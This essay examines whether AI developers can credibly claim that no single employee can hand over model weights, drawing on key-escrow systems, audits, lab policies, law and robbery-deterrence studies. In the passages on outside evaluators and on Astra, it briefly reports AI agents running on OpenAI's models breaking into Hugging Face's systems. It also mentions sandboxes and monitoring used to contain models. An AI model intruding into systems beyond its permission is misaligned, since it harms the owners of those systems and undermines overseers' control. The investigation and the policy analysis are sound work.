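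An announcement should work better against intelligence services than against gangs. A cryptocurrency holder who advertises his shared-key wallet also reveals that he has money, whereas everyone already knows that an AI lab has valuable weights. A gang may choose its victim from a leaked list and meet him once, but a foreign service is likely to study a handful of labs for years, so it has time to hear a claim and investigate it.

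But CertiK points out that failed attacks can still make sense for organisers who expect a large payout and leave the risks to people they hire. A state is in a similar position if it can have a local official withhold a travel permit from a lab employee's relative.

### Claims that outsiders can check

A developer can make its claim more credible by offering evidence that would be hard to produce if the claim were false. Technology companies and the organisation that runs the internet's naming system have tried this in several ways.

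Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* describes how a company can permanently give up a power. Apple keeps a recovery record for a user's saved passwords, protected by a group of hardware security modules. To recover her passwords, the user must enter a security code. Each module independently checks that she hasn't made too many attempts, and the group releases the record only if a majority agree. After ten failed attempts, the group destroys the record.

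An Apple employee could get around these limits by loading new firmware that allowed unlimited guesses. Apple says it has destroyed the administrative cards needed to change the firmware, and that the modules delete the private key if anyone tries to alter the firmware or access the key.

If Apple has destroyed every card, threatening an Apple employee can't change the rules, because nobody has the power to change them. But an outsider can't confirm that the cards were destroyed. He has to rely on Apple's word, backed by the damage to its reputation if somebody showed that it had lied.

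Google's Pixel 2 phone is easier to check because anyone can buy one. A security module inside the phone checks the owner's password and limits how fast anyone can guess it. The phone accepts new firmware for the module only if Google has signed it, so an employee with access to the signing key could, in principle, sign a version that lets anyone in.

Willden (2018) writes in *Insider Attack Resistance* that device makers used to lock such keys away and restrict access to a few people, which left those people open to coercion and was "risky for the employees personally". A large technology company has therefore already publicly cited its employees' safety as a reason for limiting what they can do.

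On the Pixel 2, nobody can update the firmware of the security module that checks the password without either entering the owner's password or wiping the secrets that decrypt the owner's data. Google can force an update that wipes them, for instance to refurbish a returned phone. The slides for *Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem (2019)* say that the module has no backup function, so there is no second copy of the secrets to demand.

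A sceptical intelligence service can buy these phones, take them apart, and try to install one of Google's own signed updates without the password. It doesn't have to trust Google's description, though it might still worry about a hidden flaw.

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) want to know whether its staff can read their data. In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design of the Nitro System, which underlies its cloud servers, against specific claims AWS had made. These included that AWS employees have no mechanism for logging in to the underlying machines or for reading customers' content on the encrypted storage.

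According to AWS, NCC Group found no gaps "as a matter of design" that would compromise the claims. Anyone can download the review (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). The wording is a good model for a lab because each claim names something employees can't do, so an expert can look for a counterexample. But AWS paid for the review, which covers the architecture and provides little evidence about whether every machine in every data centre follows it.

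Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone and lets users' devices check what software its servers run. Apple publishes that software and records a fingerprint of each release in a public log that it can add to but can't quietly edit. Before sending a request, the phone uses attestation to check that the server is running software listed in the log, and it encrypts the request so that only such servers can read it. Apple also says it built the servers without a way for its staff to log in remotely.

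Outside researchers can examine the published software for ways to leak data. This is strong evidence about what the software does but weaker evidence about the hardware, because Apple makes the chips that sign the attestations, and a flaw or back door in those chips could undermine the rest.

The internet's naming system, which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use, offers a public demonstration. Digital signatures protect its records against forgery, and these signatures ultimately depend on one key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, keeps that key in hardware security modules at two guarded sites in the United States.

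About four times a year, ICANN staff and outside volunteers gather at one of the sites to use the key. Seven volunteers hold cards for each site, and at least three must take part to activate a module. ICANN publishes the script, streams the ceremony live and keeps the recording. Anyone can then check the signatures from the ceremony against the published public key.

Viewers of an ICANN key ceremony can see that the multi-person rule worked that day and that everyone followed the script, but they have to trust the maker of the hardware security module that no copy of the key ever left it. ICANN also publishes the volunteers' names, which a lab shouldn't do with its keyholders. A volunteer's card is of little use without a module in ICANN's guarded safe, whereas a lab's keyholder might approve requests from a laptop at home.

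### What would carry over to weights in daily use

Each of these systems does a narrow job that rarely changes, whereas researchers work with frontier weights every day and constantly write new code to do so.

A developer could follow Apple's example and destroy the cards for the module that guards the key to the weights. The module would count approvals and release the key only to approved software, a job simple enough that its code could stay unchanged for years. But a mistake would do more harm than it would at Apple, whose users can enrol again if their recovery records are lost, since their passwords are normally still on their devices. A lab that lost its only key would lose the model, so it would need several modules at different sites before it destroyed any cards. The list of approved software also has to keep changing, so a frozen module would only enforce the rule that several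 people approve each change.

The Pixel 2's protection depends on a password that Google doesn't know. Model weights have no equivalent of the phone's owner, unless the developer gives a share of the key to an outside organisation, such as a government agency. The hostile state would then have someone else to convince or threaten. The phone's automatic wiping is easier to copy for the small module that holds the key, but it would not work for the servers where researchers install new code every day.

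AWS's claims cover the people who run the machines, but not what a customer's own employees can do with the customer's data. A lab could make and test similar claims about its administrators and its cloud provider's staff. The lab's researchers, though, are like the customer's employees, because they are supposed to work with the weights.

Private Cloud Compute would suit the servers that answer customers' questions, because they can run the same software for weeks. But publishing research code would give a lab's ideas to its competitors. The lab could instead publish only the fingerprint of each approved program. Outsiders would learn only how often the list of approved programs changed, but an auditor could later compare the programs with the public log. If the lab had secretly approved a program that copied the weights, an auditor with access to the servers could catch it whether or not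 its fingerprint was in the log.

Filmed ceremonies suit rare events, such as creating the key for a new model, enrolling keyholders or destroying administrative cards, but they can't cover hundreds of ordinary research requests a week. A lab could hide faces and locations in the footage, and ask outside witnesses to confirm what the camera couldn't show.

A developer could therefore make it fairly easy for a hostile service to believe that no one person can get the key to the weights or read them as an administrator. The service would have more trouble believing that no researcher can slowly leak the weights through ordinary work, because the evidence is in code and logs that the lab can't publish. Outsiders would need an auditor to examine that evidence for them.

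### What an auditor's word is worth

An auditor that confirms every true claim and catches nine out of ten false ones is ten times as likely to approve a true claim as a false one. Its approval would raise an undecided state's confidence in the claim from 50% to 91%, which isn't enough in the $1 billion example. Approval from a second auditor with the same record would raise it to 99%, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. If both relied on the same documents from the developer, they would probably miss the same flaw.

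Current disputes over outside evaluators give a sceptic reason to doubt a security audit. These evaluators judge how AI models behave, which is a different job, but the same companies would hire the auditors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that, according to two people familiar with the talks, both companies had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October.

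The companies dispute parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports, though it does redact confidential information, and evaluators can say whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator couldn't publish confidential information without the company's consent.

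Another example is the investigation by two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, into how AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said that when drafting and redacting the report, they took into account the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in.

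A foreign intelligence service might conclude that auditors see what the developer shows them and word their criticism carefully. Hiring an auditor with a strong reputation helps, because such an auditor has more to lose by approving a false claim, but the service would still ask who chose the auditor and who could end its contract.

Security auditors have one advantage over evaluators of model behaviour, because their report can be very short. The developer and the auditor could agree in advance on a single sentence, such as that no individual acting alone, including the chief executive, can obtain a usable copy of the weights. The auditor would have the right to say publicly at fixed intervals whether it still agreed, without the developer being able to veto the statement. Everything else, including names and products, could stay confidential, which would avoid most arguments over redaction.

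The developer shouldn't tell the auditors who the keyholders are. An auditor who knows all seven names, and which of them approves requests without reading them, would be a target for threats too. Auditors don't need the names to check that the system refuses a request with only one approval.

An auditor could also test the claim by having volunteers with normal employee access try to get the weights out, with help from expert hackers and a large prize for success. In the invented example, an employee who cooperates fully succeeds 20% of the time if the claim is false and 0.2% if it is true, so about 15 failures would make an undecided state 96% confident in the claim. The same state would need 31 failures if it threatened people instead, because some of those failures would be refusals. The state would still have to believe that the volunteers had tried their best, so someone outside the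 company should run the test and pay the prize.

Even a careful American or British auditor may not persuade a hostile government that assumes the auditor works with Western intelligence. Experts from a country the government trusts would be more convincing, but few labs would let them inspect the defences of a frontier model. ICANN can invite volunteers from around the world to its key ceremonies because they can watch the whole process without learning the key.

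### What a state can find out for itself

An intelligence service might trust its own spies more than any auditor. If Harris and Harris's sources are right that state hackers and spies regularly stole weights from leading labs, some services already know a good deal about how the labs work. A planted employee can see how far his access goes, hear colleagues complain about the approval rules, and notice who they call when they need an exception.

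Spying helps a hostile state check the claim, which makes a true claim more credible and gives a developer a practical reason not to bluff. A bluff may discourage a state with no source inside the lab, but such a state is probably less able to use an employee's access. The state with the best sources would find out that one administrator can turn off the controls, and could then threaten that person.

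Public information also affects how likely the state thinks the claim is at the outset. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that serious flaws had gone unaddressed for months, and Linwei Ding uploaded Google's confidential files for about a year. A state that took these cases as typical might give the claim only a 20% chance of being true. To become 96% confident, it would need evidence 95 times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, about four times the ratio an undecided state would need.

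A public announcement can still be useful even if a spy has already confirmed that the controls work. Intelligence services guard their best sources closely, and the officer deciding whether to threaten an engineer's father may work in another department and never see the spy's report. He can read a public statement, and a colleague who knows more can tell him to take it seriously without revealing why.

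The same secrecy can hide a failure from the developer. If a spy discovers that one person can still open an emergency account, the spy's agency will stop believing the announcement and has no reason to tell the developer.

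## Whether AI developers could truthfully make the claim today

The claim is true only if nobody acting alone can read out a usable copy of the weights, approve their own request for one, or change the controls that prevent either. OpenAI and Anthropic have each described approval rules that come close to meeting the second condition. Their public statements give weaker support for the first and little evidence for the third. Anthropic has also admitted that its defences don't cover the kind of insider that a coerced employee would become.

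### OpenAI's approval rule

OpenAI made its most specific statement about weights in a 2024 post, *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*. According to the post, a service called AccessManager sends each access request to designated approvers. Access to storage that holds model weights "requires multi-party approval", and the permission expires after a set period unless someone renews it.

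If that rule still holds and nobody can count as their own approver, the second part of the claim is true for stored weights. The first part is less certain, because approving someone's access is different from approving each copy they make. If two approvers let an engineer read the storage for 30 days for a project, and someone threatens his mother on the third day, he already has the permission he needs to copy the weights, and both approvers gave it in good faith. If 60 people a year receive one such permission each, about five hold one on any given day (60 × 30 ÷ 365), and a state would need to coerce only one of them. To protect those five, OpenAI would also have to limit what a person with valid access can take out.

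The third part depends on who can change the access policies. OpenAI says that AccessManager policies can be "stringent or flexible, tailored to the resource in question". If one administrator could loosen the policy for weights, the approval rule would protect everyone else at the company, but that administrator could still be coerced into loosening it.

OpenAI's later statements are vaguer. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) reported "significant investments in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect its research systems and unreleased weights. In a security document for OpenAI for Countries, its programme for partner governments, OpenAI promised that nobody would get access to its systems or models "without our direct approval", which one manager could give.

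In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The company says it encrypts unreleased model weights in storage and in transit, and it gives "multi-party approval" as one example of its access controls. Because this is an example and not a requirement, OpenAI could let some people reach some weights with one approval without contradicting the statement.

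According to the same document, OpenAI screens employees and contractors, trains them regularly and watches for unusual activity. It runs models in sandboxes (confined computing environments) and restricts the data they can send out "by default". The document doesn't give a limit in gigabytes or the number of people needed to change the default. OpenAI calls its list non-exhaustive, so its real controls may be stricter. Outside auditors also check its security against general industry standards, but an ordinary audit wouldn't show whether an engineer with a spy agency's help could steal a model.

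"Unreleased model weights" is also ambiguous, because it could be taken to mean only the weights of models still in development. OpenAI sells access to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, but hasn't released the weights. The natural reading of the phrase covers Astra, since anyone who wants to run it outside OpenAI's control still has to steal the weights. A developer that made the claim about individuals would do better to say "any model weights that we haven't published".

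### What OpenAI said about securing Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical level. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at that level, because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A state that stole Astra's weights would get that ability without OpenAI's restrictions.

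On 7 August 2026, when OpenAI could not yet rule out the Critical level, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", isolated test environments and restricted network access. The company also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. On release day, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described increased security for Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) "using encryption and enhanced access controls". OpenAI didn't explain there whether the enhanced controls include a second approver, or who holds the keys. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), from the same day, mentions checkpoint encryption only in a list.

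OpenAI was mainly worried about malicious users and about the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, named both as dangers the company had to guard against and didn't discuss theft by staff. Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, likewise presents sandboxes as a way to contain models during research. This emphasis is understandable after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

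Restricted networks and encrypted checkpoints would hinder a human thief as well. But an engineer may be able to change the sandbox's settings, which the model inside it is not supposed to do. OpenAI also says its universal monitoring checks models' reasoning and actions, so it might catch an employee who orders an agent to copy the weights but miss one who types the commands himself. OpenAI has probably made theft by staff harder since the summer, but what it has published about Astra doesn't establish that no individual could steal the weights.

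### Anthropic's exception for sophisticated insiders

Anthropic has been more specific about its controls and their limitations. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that its Responsible Scaling Policy requires for models with certain dangerous capabilities. Its report on activating those safeguards described two of the controls that the claim depends on: a rule that two people must authorise access to model weights, and early limits on the bandwidth for sending data out.

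Shortly before it had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, however, Anthropic amended the policy so that the standard no longer covered what it called sophisticated insiders. Broadly, these are people who have or can get access to the systems that process the weights. The amendment may have been an honest correction of a promise that was too broad, but it excluded from the standard the employees whom a state would most want to threaten.

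The exception was still in place the following year. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that defending against sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) quote this passage in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They give insiders working with a state's intelligence service as an example, and a coerced engineer fits that description.

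If the rule worked as described, Anthropic could therefore have said truthfully that two people must authorise access to its weights. By its own account, it could not have promised in February 2026 that an engineer helped by a foreign intelligence service would fail to steal them. A frightened employee needs that promise, because the service threatening him will ask what he could do with its help.

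Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect the same month, and Anthropic now publishes roadmaps of safety goals alongside it. A goal can't support a claim about the present, even if Anthropic is likely to reach it, so the company could make the claim only after it had closed the gap.

Hostile states can also learn from Anthropic's honesty that working through a well-placed employee is a promising method. Staff would be safer if the sentence stopped being true and Anthropic could delete it. Deleting it before then would hide the problem from the public, but probably not from an intelligence service with a source inside the company.

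### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three developers have published less that is relevant to individual employees. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security levels, based on RAND's scale, for models that reach particular capabilities. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, would restrict access to its riskiest models to a small group of experts. xAI said in its August 2025 risk management framework that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its models.

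| Developer | Closest public statement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Access to stored weights needs several approvals | Whether someone with valid access can copy them alone |
| Anthropic | Two people must authorise access, and limits apply to outgoing data | Sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended security levels for models with given capabilities | Which controls are in place |
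| Meta | Only a small group can reach the riskiest models | Whether one member of the group could take them |
| xAI | Security against non-state thieves | States, and so anyone a state coerces |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 11 developers whose policies address the security of model weights. Developers mostly describe that security in terms of which outside attackers they can resist, but the claim that no individual can deliver the weights is about how much power each employee has.

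### What outside ratings measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. It splits the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. Three questions concern model weights: whether the company has security practices for them, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access them.

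The companies earned eight of a possible 48 points (17%) on those three questions, by far their weakest area. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight between them, and the other 11 companies, including Meta, earned none. The researchers didn't rate xAI because it hadn't signed the commitments.

These scores measure disclosure. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a company may keep quiet about its weights for security reasons, so a company with excellent but secret controls gets the same zero as a company with none. A point for limiting access isn't strong evidence either, because a company could restrict the weights to 50 people, each of whom could still steal a copy. The cut-off date also falls before Anthropic's ASL-3 report and all of OpenAI's statements about Astra.

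*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the safety policies of 12 companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI developers' risk management. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

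Stelling and colleagues assessed more than the prevention of weight theft, so a total of 34% is weak evidence about whether one Anthropic employee could take a model. Their criticism of vague wording is more relevant here. Companies often promise to act "as appropriate" or say they "may consider" a measure, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether they have kept their word. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who would be the natural people to check whether an administrator can switch off an approval rule. Stelling and colleagues caution that they graded written commitments, and that a company's practice may be better or worse.

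ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's 2025 revision, asked for something closer to the claim. The writer wanted OpenAI to say which attackers it plans to resist, as Anthropic does, and suggested a principle that even staff should find it very hard to download the weights. The writer also complained that OpenAI had declined to share security incidents in the past.

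In Gladstone AI's April 2025 report, an unnamed former OpenAI researcher described a flaw that would have let any employee take weights. This is the only public testimony directly about the first part of the claim. If he was right, the claim was false at OpenAI while the flaw existed, but the report doesn't date the flaw. It may have existed before OpenAI introduced multi-party approval, or OpenAI may have fixed it in the two years since that post.

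The flaw and the rule may also have existed at the same time. OpenAI's published description would then have been accurate, since requests did need several approvals, but any employee who knew the trick could have skipped the request. None of the ratings would have detected this, because they all rely on documents, whereas a test in which volunteers with ordinary access try to take the weights could have.

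### What the law makes developers disclose

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to describe how they secure unreleased weights against people inside and outside the company. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet this law, which probably explains why the framework's statement covers only unreleased weights.

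According to Delaney and colleagues, neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 with nearly identical text, sets a minimum security standard. A developer describes its own plan and has to follow it. A company could comply by truthfully describing a system in which several administrators can each copy the weights alone.

The penalties may even discourage precise promises. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises two approvals for every copy breaks that promise the first time an engineer skips an approval during an outage, whereas listing multi-party approval as an example of its controls commits it to much less. Its lawyers will probably prefer the vaguer wording, even though only the precise promise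 would help a threatened employee.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect their security, trade secrets, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of thing they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A developer could therefore publish the statement that no individual can deliver the weights, and redact the number of approvers required and the products that enforce that requirement. If that statement is true, the developer has little legal excuse for leaving it out.

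California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a coerced employee secretly handed over a model and nobody was hurt, the theft could disprove the developer's claim, but this provision would not require the developer to report it.

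Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models must protect against insider threats and give the European AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, "a description of all security mitigations implemented", according to Delaney and colleagues. The office therefore learns more than the public does. But the description comes from the developer, and the office would need to inspect or test the systems to learn whether an old administrator account bypasses the mitigations. Companies that haven't signed have to show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

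Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report on insiders in a confidential annex, because the details could help a malicious employee. Developers would count the staff at each level of access, describe the approval mechanisms, and test their systems against an insider helped by a foreign intelligence service. They would also state whether they train staff to recognise coercion and give them a confidential way to report it. With this information, a regulator could come close to judging whether the claim was true. Delaney and colleagues say that these recommendations go beyond current industry practice and would be of little use unless regulators have the expertise to assess what they receive.

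### The harm of an exaggerated claim

Suppose a developer announces that no individual can deliver its weights, but one administrator still can. A foreign intelligence service learns about him from a source inside the company. If its officers threaten him, he repeats the claim as he was trained to, and they know it is false. He may believe it himself, because he could have forgotten that an account he set up years ago still works.

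The false claim also harms his colleagues, because the service now has a reason to disbelieve an engineer who truthfully says they can't reach the weights. If the company had said nothing, that engineer's denial would have done little to convince the service, but it would not have matched a statement the service knew to be false.

A false claim could also make staff less careful. An engineer who believes nobody would bother to threaten him might visit relatives in a country he would otherwise avoid, or wait a week before reporting a strange call his father received. Managers might cut the training on coercion because they think the problem is solved. Nobody has studied whether AI staff react in this way, but a company should expect staff who believe the claim to act on it.

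The announcement would put anyone who finds a flaw in the safeguards in a bad position. Until the company fixes the flaw, she knows how to get the weights out alone, which is the knowledge a state wants. By reporting it, she also tells her managers that their public statement is false, and some of them may prefer not to have that in writing. A developer that makes the claim should therefore commit to fixing any such flaw within days, and should let as few people as possible know about it until then.

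An exposed bluff would also weaken protection for staff at other companies, even those with excellent controls. In the earlier example, every developer with strong controls announced them and one in five weak developers falsely did the same, so an undecided state became 83% confident in any one announcement. If the exposed bluff convinced the state that half of weak developers make false announcements, its confidence would be only 67%.

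The company itself faces legal risk if the claim is false. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. A $1 million fine would matter little to a company worth $1 trillion. Once the company has sold shares to the public, lawsuits could cost more if investors showed they had relied on a false statement about its most valuable asset.

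A developer that can't yet make the full claim might be able to make a narrower one, such as that nobody gets access to stored weights on a single approval. OpenAI could say this today if its 2024 rule is still in force. But the statement would do little to protect people who already have access, and might even lead a state to target them. It would be better for staff if the developer removed each person's ability to act alone and tested the result before announcing it.

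The claim can also become false later, for example when a software update gives one team more access than intended. The developer would then have to warn that team's members at once, without waiting to decide what to tell the public, because they would be worth threatening and would not know it.

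## Whether announced limits have protected employees in other trades

Nobody has tested whether a foreign intelligence service leaves engineers alone once it hears that they can't deliver a model. But robbers have long threatened employees to get what they could hand over. From the late 1960s, several employers made it impossible for their staff to hand these things over, told the public, and counted the robberies that followed. If announcing such limits protects employees, robberies should have fallen.

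### Bus drivers who stopped giving change

In the 1960s American bus drivers carried cash to make change. Robberies and assaults of drivers rose fivefold between 1963 and 1968, according to *Robbery and Assault of Bus Drivers*. In May 1968 a robber shot a driver in Washington, and within eight days another driver there had died. By mid-1968 Washington had become the first city to adopt a scrip plan in response. Passengers put their fare in a locked box, and anyone without the exact amount got a coupon instead of change. By the end of August 1969, 34 cities had exact fares and locked boxes, according to *Crime on the Bus*.

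Chaiken, Lawless and Stevenson (1974), in *The Impact of Police Activity on Crime*, a RAND study for New York City, found that bus robberies there rose from almost none in early 1968 to 67 a month just before the buses began requiring exact fares. There were seven or fewer in every month afterwards. They also cite a Stanford Research Institute study of 15 cities, where monthly bus robberies fell by an average of 98% after the change.

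This is the best evidence for the prediction, although the study's design is weak. The Stanford study compared each city only with its own past, using the period from one to six months before the change and four to nine months after. Cities also tend to act when a crime is at its worst, so robberies might have fallen somewhat anyway. But it is very unlikely that they dropped to almost nothing in so many cities by coincidence.

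Some of the robbers probably moved to New York's subway, where robberies had been growing by 46% a year before buses introduced exact fares and grew by 92% a year afterward. Chaiken and colleagues think the buses had drawn robbers away from the subway in 1968 and 1969, and that subway robberies then returned to their earlier upward trend. But the subway gained only a fraction of the robberies that the buses lost.

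Exact fares also didn't protect drivers from people who weren't after money, because a limit on what an employee can hand over removes only one reason to attack him. In the first four months of 1974, Oakland's bus company still counted 25 physical assaults on drivers.

### Clerks who could not open the safe

The only randomised experiment on the question took place in Southern California. For *Robbery Deterrence* (1975), Crow and Bull worked with the company behind the 7-Eleven chain and with former armed robbers on their own staff. They matched 120 convenience stores in two groups of 60 and tossed a coin to decide which group got the treatment. All 60 treated stores put up four kinds of sign, including a notice on the register that it held less than $35 and one on the safe with the words "Clerk cannot open this safe".

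Over eight months in 1975, robbers hit the treated stores 40 times and the others 57 times, a difference of 30%. Crow and Bull called this significant, with a probability of 2% that it arose by chance. But 2% is the chance of exactly 57 of the 97 robberies falling on the untreated stores. The usual test uses the chance of 57 or more, which is about 5%, or about 10% if a difference in either direction would count. The data are compatible with anything from a halving of robberies to a slight rise. That range is probably too narrow, because it assumes the 97 robberies were independent, but most of them happened at a few stores.

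In *Robbery Deterrence*, a review of the experiment's methods, Motoyama, Rubenstein and Hartjens (1980) accepted only one of its conclusions at the conventional 5% level: robberies fell in stores that robbers had already hit often, while the treatment made little difference in the other stores.

The signs were also only part of the treatment. Staff cleared advertisements from the windows so that people outside could see in, and the researchers trained 79% of the people who worked in the stores to greet customers, watch for loiterers and keep little cash in the register. If robbers stayed away, it may have been because they disliked being seen. The average loss per robbery was no lower in the treated stores, which hints that the money had little to do with their decision.

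Evidence on signs alone is thinner and mixed. *Cash Reduction and Robbery Prevention in Australian Betting Shops* (Clarke and McGrath, 1990) cites as a contrary result a 1988 study by Hunter, which found that Florida stores with signs about restricted safes were no less likely to be robbed. Stores may have put up the signs because robbers were already targeting them, which would hide any benefit. Hobby's *Convenience Store Crime Prevention* claims 25% fewer robberies where a sign says clerks can't open the safe, but names no study.

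None of this work shows what happens to an employee when a robber ignores the sign and the employee truthfully says they can't comply. Crow and Bull wanted to measure violence too, but robbers used it so rarely that the study would have needed many more stores.

### Betting shops in Victoria

Clarke and McGrath followed about 430 betting outlets run by a state agency in Victoria, Australia. In late 1980 the agency gave selling staff a cash box with a time lock. A year later it limited the cash in each drawer to A$500, and in late 1987 it put time locks on the main safes. Notices at the entrances advertised the measures everywhere except in very low-risk country areas.

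| Average robberies a year | 1979–80 | 1982–86 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting shops | 43.5 | 13.4 | −69% |
| Banks | 39.5 | 85.4 | +116% |
| All commercial premises | 323 | 345 | +7% |

The betting shops had the same sort of robbers and the same police as the banks, so a general fall in crime is an unlikely explanation. The police counts also closely matched the agency's own records. The cash boxes cost A$360,000 to fit, and Clarke and McGrath estimate that they had saved about A$614,000 by the end of 1986, assuming that betting-shop robberies would otherwise have followed the trend elsewhere.

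Then in 1987 betting-shop robberies nearly tripled, from 10 to 28 (banks also had a bad year), and the average amount stolen rose above its 1979 level. Robbers can't have got that much from drawers holding A$500. Some probably made staff open the main safes, which still had no time locks. If so, the shops had limited what most employees could hand over most of the time but left a larger sum within reach. A developer with an approval rule for researchers but an emergency account for one administrator has the same gap.

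After the agency fitted the new safes, robberies fell to 14 in 1988, when bank robberies also halved. The only robbery in the first half of 1989 netted five Australian dollars. Clarke and McGrath suggest that news of the safes took time to reach robbers, even with notices on the doors.

### Pharmacies with time-delay safes

Armed robbers who target pharmacies for opioids want to leave quickly. The average pharmacy robbery in British Columbia took less than two minutes, and some took under 35 seconds, according to Abbotsford News' *Pharmacies ordered to use drug safes after surge in robberies*. A time-delay safe opens minutes after an employee enters the code, and the employee can't shorten the wait.

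The American pharmacy chain CVS fitted time-delay safes in about 150 stores in and around Indianapolis in 2015. CVS Health's *Preventing Pharmacy Diversion with Time Delay Safes* (2019) reports that robberies at its Indianapolis stores had fallen 70% since then. According to WisPolitics, the company later claimed a 50% decline in other places where it had installed the safes. Both figures are the company's own, and CVS credits the safes "in combination with other measures".

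The Indianapolis police instead credited arrests for the drop in pharmacy robberies. The Indy Channel's *Fewer pharmacy robberies in Indy but problem has moved to soft targets* (2016) counts 154 robberies across the city in the first five months of 2015 and only 12 in the last three. Police had arrested 40 people they held responsible for more than 100 robberies. CVS and Walgreens had also started hiring off-duty officers as guards, and the remaining robbers were turning to pharmacies inside grocery stores.

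The statewide figures are inconclusive. Federal counts in Pharmacy Times' *Recent Pharmacy Robbery Statistics* (2017) put Indiana at 170 robberies in 2015 and 78 in 2016, while neighbouring states reportedly saw more. Walgreens had installed its safes in Indiana a year before CVS, according to *Indiana Leads Country in Pharmacy Robberies* (2015). Pharmacy Times adds that one unnamed retailer suffered 87% of the 2015 losses. If that retailer was CVS, robbers may have been avoiding Walgreens because of its safes and robbing CVS instead. That would be good evidence that the safes protect staff in the stores that have them, but also that chains slower to install them may face more robberies.

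In Canada, regulators required the safes in every community pharmacy, so a robber couldn't switch to a chain without them. British Columbia's rules took effect in September 2015. The College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *DrugSafeBC Update* (2016) reports 39 pharmacy robberies in the province in 2014 and 41 in the first eight and a half months of 2015, followed by a steep drop. The regulator's summary, *An evaluation of bylaw and policy changes on pharmacy robberies*, cites a 94% decrease in Vancouver "as a result of" the rules.

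The evaluation behind that figure is more careful and doesn't claim to have shown a cause. It found no detectable effect on Vancouver Island, where robberies were already rare. In Vancouver, robberies had started to fall in 2014. Bob Nakagawa, one of the five people who wrote the evaluation, headed the regulator when it launched the rules.

Ontario followed in March 2023. Pharmacy robberies in Toronto fell from 60 in the first months of 2023 to 10 in the same period of 2024, according to CTV News' *Special safes led to a dramatic drop in pharmacy robberies in Toronto* (2024). In neighbouring Peel they fell by 59% in 2023 and by another 75% in 2024, a total fall of about 90%, according to regional police figures cited in the Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Practice Insight*. Police had also been urging pharmacies since 2022 to buy better cameras and panic alarms, so the safes may not explain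 the whole fall. Still, robberies fell similarly in two provinces eight years apart, which makes a run of lucky arrests a less convincing explanation than it is in Indianapolis.

CVS also announces what the safes do but conceals how they work. ABC11's *CVS adds time-delay safes in NC stores to prevent opioid robberies* (2019) describes bright red warnings on the front doors of CVS stores in North Carolina. When CBS News wanted to film one of the safes, CVS and the police objected that this would compromise security.

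### The limit and the announcement

Most of these employers introduced the limit and publicised it at the same time, so their figures can't separate the effect of the limit from the effect of the publicity. Bus companies couldn't have separated the two, since anyone who rode would learn that the driver gave no change.

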